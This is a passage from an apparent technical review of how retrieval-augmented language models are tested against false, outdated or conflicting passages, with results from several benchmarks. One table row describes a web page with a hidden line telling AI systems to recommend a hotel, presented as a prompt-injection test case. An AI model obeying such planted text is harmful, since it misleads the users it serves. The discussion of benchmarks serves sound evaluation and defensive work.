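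Scores from different graders aren't comparable either. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27 per cent of the facts as fully present compared with their 36 per cent. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than people did to all 20 systems that both had marked. The leading system's share of vital facts was 48 per cent when GPT-4.1 marked it and 39 per cent when people did. A pass mark set with one grader may therefore be too easy or too hard with another.

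### When only a coarser answer is justified

A question about a single fact can also have several correct answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a test called GRANOLA QA around this. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the Barbican Centre is the finest answer, and London and the UK are correct but coarser. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and a second score rewards precision:

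informativeness = exp(−λ × (level − 1)), or 0 if the answer matches no level

The most specific answer is level 1. If the tester sets λ to 0.69, each step to a less specific level halves the score, so "the Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" 0.5 and "the UK" 0.25.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. A language model wrote the coarser answers from short descriptions in Wikidata, a public database. In a hand check of 124 questions, every answer was correct, although 6 per cent were trivial ("a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer) and 9 per cent were in the wrong order.

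The models, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, answered without retrieved passages, and their answers tended to be too specific. PaLM 2-M got about half of the questions wrong, and only about 5 per cent of its answers were correct but coarse. Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common. If the samples gave three different days in 1958 as someone's date of birth, the final answer would be "1958". Errors fell to about 36 per cent, correct but coarse answers rose to about 20 per cent, and the model abstained on 7 per cent of questions.

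These figures imply that the share of answers at the finest level fell from about 45 to about 37 per cent, so the method also replaced some precise correct answers with vaguer ones. Yona and colleagues report a gain in informativeness as well as accuracy, but the gain in informativeness depends on λ. If a coarser answer is worth half as much as the finest one, the original method scores about 0.475 (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) and the new one about 0.47 (0.37 + 0.5 × 0.20).

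GRANOLA QA always gives the most credit to the finest true answer, so the tester needs to change the scale for RAG. When the model receives only the summary of the town history, the finest answer it can justify is "around 1930". That answer should be level 1, and "1931" should count as unsupported even though it is true. If the bridge is invented, "1931" can only be a guess. The citation check at TREC can catch such guesses in longer answers. An assessor compares each sentence with the passage it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, so "the bridge opened in 1931" would lose marks if it cited the summary.

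A score for similarity of meaning can't replace the list of levels, because it barely separates correct coarse answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a model trained to compare texts, to measure how similar each kind of answer was to the most detailed answer. The average was 0.28 for correct coarse answers and 0.26 for wrong ones.

### Asking a grader which answer is better

For broad questions, many researchers ask a language model to choose between two answers instead of using a list. A well-known example is the evaluation of Microsoft's GraphRAG, a system designed for questions about a whole collection of documents. GraphRAG extracts a network of entities and relations from the documents, groups closely connected entities, and writes a summary of each group, which it can use to answer. According to Zeng, Luo and colleagues, a grader compared GraphRAG's answers with another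 system's on comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and directness, then chose an overall winner. Only directness clearly favours a short answer.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues found faults in both the questions and the grading. A language model had written the questions from a rough description of the collection, made from the beginnings and ends of documents. When they used this method on a Harry Potter novel, one of the questions was how to predict box-office success, which no passage in the novel could answer. The grader was also more likely to pick an answer if it was longer or came first. They showed this by comparing two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, which also searches a network of entities. Swapping the order changed the win rates by more than 30 points.

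In the usual evaluation, LightRAG beat plain passage retrieval by 72 to 28 per cent, but its answers were usually longer and were always shown to the grader first. Zeng, Luo and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, allowed ties, repeated the grading and adjusted the shorter answer to match the length of the longer one. Plain retrieval then did slightly better. Their framework also uses new questions that stay closer to the text, so grading bias may not explain the whole reversal.

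Equalising the length of answers makes sense when comparing their content, but in a test of detail it would remove the difference the tester wants to measure. For example, one model may answer the question about the opening year in a word and another in a page. It is better to leave the answers as they are and test whether the grader favours longer ones. The tester can take answers with the right level of detail, add true but irrelevant statements from the passages, and ask the grader to compare each padded copy with its original in both orders. A grader that often prefers the padded copy isn't fit to judge the level of detail.

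This check is still needed with a newer grader. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports that the order of the answers strongly affected GPT-4o's choices and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.4's. The main finding was the same with both graders. Plain retrieval won on comprehensiveness, meaning coverage of the details the question required, while the version of GraphRAG that draws on the whole collection won on diversity, meaning a broad view. Naming only an overall winner would hide this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a system for broad or narrow questions.

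### When the question leaves the detail open

Some questions don't make clear how much detail the user wants. "When was the Marrowby Bridge built?" could be answered with 1931 or with 1928 to 1931, and "Tell me about the Marrowby Bridge" could be answered with a sentence or a page. Yona and colleagues suggest rewording such questions, for example by asking "in what year" instead of "when". This makes scoring easier but removes the ambiguity of real users' questions, so testers should report results for both wordings separately. If a model does well only on the reworded questions, it can provide the level of detail it is asked for but can't infer the right level when the question leaves it open.

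For the open wording, one person's list is a weak standard. In Voorhees's pilot, two assessors each made their own list for every question. The best system scored 0.69 with one assessor's lists and 0.76 with the other's, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed. If several people write lists independently, the tester can require only the facts that most of them considered essential and make the others optional. Both a short and a fuller account of the bridge can then pass, while an answer with digressions about the market and the church still loses marks.

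The right level of detail also depends on the instructions given to the model. If an operator's prompt limits answers to two sentences, the test should use that prompt, and the lists should contain only what fits in two sentences. Otherwise the model will lose marks for following the prompt.

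## Testing the model with false passages

In most of the tests so far, the passages were true, so a model could get the opening year of the Marrowby Bridge right by reading them carefully. The travel page incorrectly gives 1913, so a model can read it carefully and still get the year wrong.

### Which texts count as misinformation

Misinformation is a false claim stated as fact. Several other kinds of text cause similar errors, but the model should respond to them differently.

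| Kind of text | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A travel page gives 1913 as the opening year | Keep 1913 from becoming the answer |
| Outdated text | A 1960 guidebook gives the width of the bridge before the widening of 1967 | Use a newer figure, or give the old one with its date |
| Ambiguity | A railway bridge, also called the Marrowby Bridge, opened in 1889 | Make clear which bridge the answer is about, or give both years |
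| Opinion | A columnist writes that the bridge "only really opened" with the widening in 1967 | Leave it out, or attribute it to the columnist |
| Hidden instruction | A page contains a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain hotel | Ignore the line |

A test should score the guidebook, the travel page and the hidden instruction separately. Repeating 1913 is an error, but quoting the guidebook along with its date is not. The hidden instruction may contain no false claim. It tests whether the model obeys text that it should only read, and a model could ignore the instruction but still treat the travel page as true.

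Published tests don't always make these distinctions. *RAGStress*, a benchmark from October 2026, uses articles with a wrong answer to represent both stale content and data-entry mistakes. But the articles have no dates, so a model can't tell that one is old.

### Choices in building the test

The tester first chooses which fact to alter, which must be the one that answers the question. The rest of the passage should fit the change. If the town history says that work started in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1913, a model can detect the error without any other information about Marrowby. This is a fair test of whether the model notices contradictions, but real misinformation is often consistent.

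Results also depend on whether the model knows the true answer, since its memory can then contradict the passage. To learn how the system will behave on a company's private documents, a tester should use facts the model can't have memorised, and check that it can't answer the questions without the passages (a closed-book run).

The tester must also choose how plausible to make the falsehood. The year 1913 fits the period and looks like a typo, whereas 2031 is impossible for a bridge that has already opened. People who haven't seen the true answer should rate the plausibility, because what seems obvious to the tester may not be obvious to a reader.

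Tests can also vary the number of false passages and whether any true ones remain. As in the noise tests, the total length of the prompt needs to stay constant. If no true passage remains and the model knows nothing about the subject, "a travel page gives 1913" is a better reply than just "1913". When a model should overrule a passage is a separate question.

The tester can also add a warning to the prompt that passages may be false. The warning might make the model more careful, or it might only make it refuse more often, so the tester should try the same warning with clean passages.

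These runs would cover most of the choices for the Marrowby Bridge, with unrelated passages filling each prompt to five:

| Run | Passages about the bridge | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | What the model already knows |
| Clean | The council record | How well it uses a true passage |
| Answer removed | The record without the year | The effect of text that lacks the answer |
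| False only | The record with 1913 in place of 1931 | Whether memory or caution keeps the false year out |
| One against one | The true record and the travel page, in both orders | Whether the true passage protects the model |
| Outnumbered | The true record and three pages giving 1913 | Whether repetition outweighs it |

For each answer, the scorer should record whether the model gave the true year, the planted year, both, another wrong year or no year. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confident "1913", because both count as failures.

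### RAGStress

*RAGStress* varies the kind and severity of the falsehood more systematically than the other tests discussed below. It starts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each of 14,042 questions became a short reference article, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produced twelve corrupted versions of every article. There are four kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

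- **False fact:** the article names a wrong option as the correct answer.
- **Contradiction:** the article keeps the correct answer and adds a statement that another option is correct.
- **Numeric typo:** a number in the correct answer gains, loses or swaps a digit, but the letter of the option stays right.
- **Off-topic text:** the article keeps the correct answer and gains two or three unrelated sentences. The paper calls this "relevance poisoning".

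All 182,546 articles went into one index. A filter limited each search to one kind and severity of corruption, which kept the search method the same. Five models answered 700 questions in 15 conditions: the twelve corruptions, a closed-book run, a run with clean articles and a run with no filter. The prompt did not warn the models about corrupted articles. Each search returned five articles, but with a filter on, only one available article had been written for the question being asked, so the other four concerned different questions.

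The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic text | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
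| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| False fact | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| No filter | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The models score almost the same with clean articles. When the articles contain false facts, Opus 4.6 still answers about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B answers only 30 per cent. The margin of error on a single score is at most 3.7 points with 700 questions, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap.

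The severity of false facts made almost no difference to scores. No model's score varied by more than 3 points between the subtle version, which used the most confusable wrong option, and the obvious version, which used a clearly inferior one. Either the plausibility of the article's answer had little effect on the models that followed it, or Claude 3 Haiku did not reliably pick inferior options. Nobody checked the severity labels by hand.

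### Harm compared with having no passages

The paper measures harm as the drop from the clean score. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B (71 points) and Qwen3-32B (70 points) are about equally vulnerable. But Llama got most of its correct answers from the clean article, and would have lost 56 points with no article at all. Comparing the false-fact score with the closed-book score excludes that loss and gives a different result, a drop of 15 points for Llama.

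| Model | Lost if the article disappears | Further loss if the article is false | Known answers abandoned, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 points | 3.9 points | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 53.2 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 15.1 | 36% |

The last column divides the further loss by the closed-book score. This gives the minimum share of correct closed-book answers that a model lost, because the model may also have answered some questions correctly only when given the false article, which would offset some of the losses. Qwen3-32B lost at least 64 per cent of its correct closed-book answers, making it by far the most easily misled of the five models.

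Opus 4.6 did nearly as well with a false article as with no article, most likely because it relied on its memory when the article contradicted it. MMLU is an old public benchmark and probably part of every model's training data, so memory was unusually useful here. Opus would have no memory of a company's internal price list, so its 75 per cent here can't be used to predict how often it would reject a false price.

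The closed-book scores need checking because Opus 4.6 scored lower than Qwen3-32B, although it is newer and generally stronger. The scorer took the first letter from A to D in each response. If it also matched letters inside words, it would read a reply beginning "Based on" as B. More seriously for a test of misinformation, a reply such as "The article gives C, but the correct answer is B" would count as C, so models that explain the error before correcting it would look misled. The 45-point gap between Opus and Qwen under false facts would probably remain if the scoring were fixed, but the paper's claim that closed-book knowledge doesn't predict robustness depends partly on the doubtful closed-book scores.

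The paper also needs correcting where it reports that false facts and contradictions overturned 25 to 72 per cent of the answers that were right with clean articles. That range fits false facts but not contradictions. Opus still answered 89.2 per cent correctly overall with contradictions, so they can't have overturned more than about 11 per cent of the answers it got right with clean articles.

### When the article contradicts itself

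In the contradiction runs, the true answer was still in the article, just before the false one. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 both scored about 15 points higher than with false facts alone, and Qwen3-32B scored 12 points higher, but Claude Sonnet 4 did no better.

Severity here meant how assertive the false statement was. The subtle version hedged, and the obvious version made a bold, unqualified claim.

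| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 23.1% | 33.9% |

All five models scored lowest with the moderate version, although Opus 4.6's score barely changed. This is possibly because a hedged claim is easy to dismiss and an emphatic one seems suspicious, while a calm one reads like an ordinary correction. For the four models other than Opus, the gap between the moderate and obvious versions is too large to be chance, even if the two runs are treated as separate samples, although the paper cautions that some of the gaps could be chance.

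The test's weakness is its severity labels, because each level came from one instruction to one model. The 700 questions therefore thoroughly test only one way of writing a "moderate" contradiction. If that instruction produced a phrase like "recent research has corrected this", the phrase rather than the severity could have caused the dip. Using several differently worded instructions per level, and having people rate the resulting passages, would settle which one did.

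The false statement also always came after the true one. Models can be sensitive to position, so some of the damage may come from this order. Repeating the test with the order reversed would be easy and would show how much the order contributes.

### The mixed collection

Without the filter, the search could return any of the 13 versions of an article. About 79 per cent of what it returned was corrupted, yet the models did far better than with false facts alone. Opus scored 95 per cent and even Llama reached 75. The paper rightly concludes that a score on a mixed collection shouldn't be used to measure worst-case performance.

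This condition was easier than the figure of 79 per cent suggests, because half of the corrupted versions still give only the correct option. If all five retrieved articles were about the question, and the corrupted ones were spread evenly over the four kinds, the model would see roughly one clean article, one with a typo, one with off-topic text, one with a contradiction and one with a false fact. Four of the five would contain the right answer, and the fifth would give only a wrong one. The wrong answers might also differ, since each severity level could use a different option.

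Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower with this mixture than with no articles at all. This is a reason for caution with those two models, but it doesn't show how much misinformation a collection can hold before answers get worse. To measure that, the tester would have to control the number of false passages in the prompt and increase it one at a time.

### Was the uninformative text uninformative?

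The closed-book scores contradict the paper's other main conclusion, that text which merely lacks useful information does little harm. The paper bases this on the finding that off-topic text lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. But the supposedly uninformative articles must have contained useful information, because Opus 4.6 answered 78.6 per cent of the questions without articles and at least 99.3 per cent with them, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 42 to 94 per cent.

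The explanation, given in the appendix, is that this corruption kept the correct answer and only added two or three off-topic sentences after it. The main text instead describes the procedure as replacing an article's content with filler on a related topic. Every article follows a template that states the letter and wording of the correct option, so the models still received the answer explicitly.

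The experiment shows that a short digression rarely distracts a model from an answer stated that plainly. The one exception was Llama, which fell to 89.1 per cent with the most distant off-topic sentences, 9.5 points below its clean score. The search can't explain much of that drop, because Qwen3-32B scored 99.1 per cent in the same condition. To test really uninformative text, the tester would have to delete the answer, as in the "answer removed" run above. A sensible model should then score about as well as it does closed-book.

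The results for numeric typos have a similar flaw. This corruption introduces errors such as changing 1931 to 1913. But if the article says "the correct answer is B) 1913" and option B in the question is 1931, the model can answer B and be marked right. In ordinary use there are no option letters, so the user would get the wrong year. The paper also doesn't explain how the procedure handled questions whose answers contain no number, which must be common in subjects such as philosophy. The small drop in accuracy from typos is therefore no reason to tolerate wrong digits in a real collection.

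### A test that warns the model

In TRC Bench, Zhou and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They replaced the retrieved documents for 50 RGB questions with misleading ones, often with small errors of time, place or event. The questions are open, so the model doesn't see the true answer in a list of options. In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that documents "may contain noise and factually incorrect information" and told it to decline if the documents don't contain the answer. The score is the percentage of responses that don't include the planted false answer.

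| Model | False answer avoided |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% |
| Eleven open models | 0–6% |

Even with an explicit warning, the best model repeated the false answer in about a quarter of cases, and the open models almost always did. Differences between the top scores mean little, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 are only one answer apart and the 95 per cent interval for a score of 74 runs from about 60 to 84.

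The score also measures only whether a model avoids the false answer, which is narrower than resistance to misinformation. A model that refused every question would get 100 per cent, as would one that always gave a different wrong answer. But models may lose points for mentioning the false answer to correct it. Only reading the responses would show whether this explains part of the 42-point gap between the two Claude models.

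Opus 4.6 got about 75 per cent on false facts in RAGStress without a warning and 72 per cent here with one. These scores don't show that warnings fail, because one test counts correct letters, the other counts responses without a particular phrase, and the questions differ. Zhou and colleagues didn't run their test without the warning or report closed-book scores, so their results can't show whether a model resisted the false passages because of the warning or because of what it remembered.

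### Misleading discussions from Reddit

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected falsehoods from real discussions, whereas those in the two benchmarks above were created for testing. Their benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, all rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The model must decide whether each claim is true or false. About half are true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

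They searched Reddit for posts related to each claim and gathered 16,331 documents as evidence. GPT-4 then judged each claim using one document at a time. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if it found the document irrelevant. This gave 2,685 supporting, 1,812 misleading and 11,834 unrelated documents.

Eight models judged the claims with no documents, with the top one or top five documents from an ordinary search, and with only the documents labelled misleading. The prompts included a warning that the context might be unrelated or wrong.

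| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
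| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without them, although some of the drops, such as o4-mini's, are small enough to be chance when taken individually. Retrieving five documents instead of one raised the share of claims that came with a misleading document from 21 to 45 per cent. But four models did better with five documents than with one, and four did worse, so the extra documents also brought something useful.

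This is good evidence that retrieval from an unreliable source can be worse than no retrieval, but not that retrieval usually harms fact-checking. Only 36 per cent of the claims had any supporting document in the collection, which limited how much even a perfect search could help. The claims are also public and heavily discussed, so the models probably remembered some of PolitiFact's verdicts.

The last column is harder to interpret because a document is labelled "misleading" when GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict, whether or not the document caused the error. Some of these documents may be harmless posts about claims that GPT-4 would have misjudged anyway. The 788 claims with a misleading document are therefore likely to be harder than average, and comparing the last column with the first overstates the harm these documents do. The right baseline would be a closed-book score on the same 788 claims.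 When two other models repeated the labelling on a sample, they largely agreed with GPT-4 on which documents were supporting or misleading, with a kappa of 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

RAGuard also tests abilities other than resisting misinformation, such as handling opinion and dates. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues point out that the misleading posts rarely contain an explicit falsehood and mostly distort through emphasis or omission. In one example, a model took a writer's doubts about a claim as evidence against it. In another, the model treated a post about the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010. A RAGuard score would therefore be much more useful to a news service that retrieves from forums than to a vendor who wants to show that a product resists false facts.

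In a comparison using 64 claims, two people with little political knowledge judged the claims better when they had the documents, while two with doctorates in neighbouring fields did well with or without them. Four people are too few to show that people generally do better than the models, but the result suggests that the posts contained useful evidence that the models failed to use.

### False health advice

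The most damaging results come from health questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about Covid-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages and news articles as helpful or harmful. The researchers added documents that a language model had written to mislead, and gave six models one document at a time.

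A second model judged whether each response agreed with the medical evidence about the treatment. The table gives the percentage of responses that agreed when the questions were neutrally worded. The last row gives the result for the most damaging of six sets of machine-written documents.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1: other treatments | GPT-5: other treatments | GPT-4.1: Covid-19 | GPT-5: Covid-19 |
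|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, from the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Written to mislead | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4.1 answered correctly about nine times in ten, but with a single harmful web page it was wrong more often than right. With the worst of the deliberately misleading documents, it answered correctly on other treatments less than one time in twenty. The four other models followed the same pattern, and all scored below 3 per cent with those worst documents.

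The models were much harder to mislead about Covid-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more carefully on this subject because it attracted so much misinformation. The difference could also come from the documents, since the harmful Covid-19 pages were news articles from early in the pandemic and the others came from the general web. But the difference also appears with the machine-written documents, which were produced the same way for both sets of questions, so the training explanation is more believable. This difference also means that testing a model on famous falsehoods will make it look safer than it is on obscure ones.

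The wording of the question also mattered. Some versions presupposed the right answer and others the wrong one, for instance by putting "My doctor told me that" before a false claim about a treatment. For the 27 questions on other treatments, this change lowered GPT-4.1's score from about 93 to 67 per cent with no document, and from 51 to 33 per cent with a harmful document. Users often already believe something about the answer, so a test that asks only neutral questions misses a common source of error.

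The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat each document as an independent test. The 175 harmful pages on other treatments belong to only 27 questions, and pages promoting the same remedy are likely to succeed or fail together. The drops are large enough to remain clear with wider margins, but the 6-point difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with harmful pages is not.

Giving the model a single document is also a harsh test, because most systems retrieve several. In further experiments with GPT-4.1, Amirshahi and colleagues varied the mix of harmful and helpful documents and found that the model could stay accurate when helpful ones were present. Operators would therefore benefit from counting how often their search returns a harmful page without a helpful one.

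## Deciding which source the model should believe

When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, either one may be wrong. A test with only false passages leaves out the cases where the passage is right and the model is wrong. A model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score on this test, even though retrieval would never improve its answers.

### Two error rates

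The tester should pair each false passage with a case in which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. A closed-book run sorts the questions. Those the model answers correctly get a false passage, and those it answers incorrectly get a true one. The tester then calculates two rates:

false claims accepted = answers that follow a false passage ÷ questions with a false passage

corrections missed = answers that don't follow a true passage ÷ questions with a true passage

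If the model abstained in the closed-book run, the question belongs in neither group, because the passage has no memorised answer to contradict.

The two groups still differ, because correct closed-book answers are mostly about famous subjects, and many wrong ones are guesses that retrieved text easily overrides. Facts that changed after training are a harder test, because the old answer may appear many times in the training data. The tester could pair a true report that one company has a new chief executive with an invented report, in the same style, that another company does.

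Suppose that model A accepts 95 per cent of true corrections and resists 70 per cent of false claims, while model B accepts 40 per cent and resists 95 per cent. If p is the share of conflicting passages that are false, then

accuracy on conflicts = (1 − p) × corrections accepted + p × false claims resisted

This comes to 0.95 − 0.25p for A and 0.40 + 0.55p for B. The two are equal when p is 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or about 69 per cent.

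| Conflicting passages that are false | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 69% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 89.5% |

A test of resistance alone would put B ahead by 25 points, but A is more accurate unless more than about two-thirds of the conflicting passages are false. The formula counts resistance as a correct answer, which overstates accuracy when the model's memory is also wrong. It also treats the two errors as equally harmful. If accepting a false claim does five times as much harm as missing a correction, B becomes the safer choice once about 31 per cent of the conflicting passages are false.

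An operator can estimate p by collecting real questions where a retrieved passage contradicts the model's closed-book answer and having a person check which is right. A vendor can't know p for each customer's documents, so it should report both error rates.

### Both errors in ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a passage, with the original passage, and with altered copies of it. To make alterations that ranged from slight to absurd, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names, for example from "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

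| Model | False claim accepted | Correct memory kept | Correction accepted | Wrong memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

The first two columns of figures cover false passages and the last two cover true ones. The remaining answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memory. All six models accepted most corrections, so they differed mainly in how often they accepted false claims. Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections about equally often, but Opus kept a correct memory 26 percentage points more often, so it is the better of the two for almost any mix of true and false passages.

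The paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7 per cent for Opus, half the 31.3 per cent in its breakdown. The smaller figure seems to be a share of all conflicts, including those in which the passage was right, so it understates how often a false passage misled the model. The paper's overall accuracy is the simple average of the model's accuracy when the passage was right and when it was false, which amounts to assuming that half of the conflicting passages are false.

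These rates depend heavily on which falsehoods the tester chooses. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It changed its answer to 30 or 45 when the passage gave that figure, but still answered 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. Filling a test with absurd doses would therefore make a model look much more resistant to misinformation.

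A further experiment shows how a model can appear to resist false claims better while getting worse. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, Opus accepted 24 per cent of false claims instead of 29. But it kept a correct answer from memory only one percentage point more often, and it accepted 78 per cent of corrections instead of 90. GPT-4o benefited from the extra documents. It accepted 38 per cent of false claims instead of 58, and its acceptance of corrections fell by less than 4 points.

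Another option is to reduce one error by deliberately accepting more of the other. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage, ranked the probability of each among answers produced the same way, and kept the answer with the higher rank. On the scale used in the table, false claims accepted fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while wrong memories kept rose from 4 to 17 per cent. If answers that matched neither source are left out, this method reduces total errors only when more than about a quarter of the conflicting passages are false.

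The wording of the prompt also affects how much the model relies on the passage rather than its memory. GPT-4 followed the passage less often when told it could use its own judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the passage. Such prompts can be hard to compare. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found that its two most extreme prompts produced answers in different formats, so a scorer that handled one format better couldn't measure the change in reliance. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer makes it rely more on memory. The tester should therefore measure both error rates again after changing the prompt or model.

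### One passage against several

How much a model relies on its memory also depends on whether any passage supports what it remembers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model a question without giving it any passages and had it write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. A second model checked that each passage supported the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

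Earlier studies created false passages by swapping a name, and found that models tended to keep their memorised answers. The swaps often made the passages incoherent. For example, one passage called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. When Xie and colleagues used coherent passages instead, the models followed them almost every time. The table shows the share of answers that matched the model's memory, counting only answers that matched either the memory or the opposing passages. The questions come from PopQA, a set about people, places and works in Wikidata.

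| Passages for the memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

A single supporting passage made a great difference. GPT-4 kept its memorised answer half the time even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the ratio doesn't show whether keeping the answer was a mistake. Before filtering, GPT-4 got 49 per cent of the PopQA questions wrong when answering from memory, and in at least one published example the "opposing" passage gave the true answer. The ratio therefore includes both correct answers that GPT-4 was right to keep and wrong answers that it should have changed. Splitting the results by whether the memorised answer was correct would separate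 the two.

The order of the passages affected some models. Given one passage supporting its memorised answer and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B kept that answer 33 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 per cent when it came last. GPT-4's figure changed by only 2 percentage points.

### Results for newer models

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote false documents for 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. Without a document, every model had answered each of these questions correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. They also used the passages by Xie and colleagues and a third set, FaithEval, whose claims are openly absurd.

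The five models together adopted the false answer more than half the time on everything except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. So coherent falsehoods remain a problem for current models, even on subjects they know. But the study includes only facts that the models know, so it measures only one of the two error rates. It can't show whether GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are better at judging passages or simply less willing to accept them.

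*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Sun et al., 2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that depend on memory fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when highly plausible text contradicted what the model remembered. This result, too, measures only how well the model resists such text.

In RAGStress, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the false articles and still used the clean ones, so it wasn't ignoring the retrieved text altogether. But true corrections in real documents are usually harder to recognise than the answers in RAGStress's articles.

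### Rules for weighing sources

A model or its operator could settle conflicts by a fixed rule, but each of the obvious rules works only in some cases.

| Rule | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust memory | A page gives an absurd boiling point for water | The town elected a new mayor after the model's training ended |
| Follow the majority of passages | One page has a typing error and four independent pages don't | Three travel sites copied 1913 from one another, and only the council record has 1931 |
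| Follow the most credible source | The council record contradicts a travel page | A false page claims to quote the council record |
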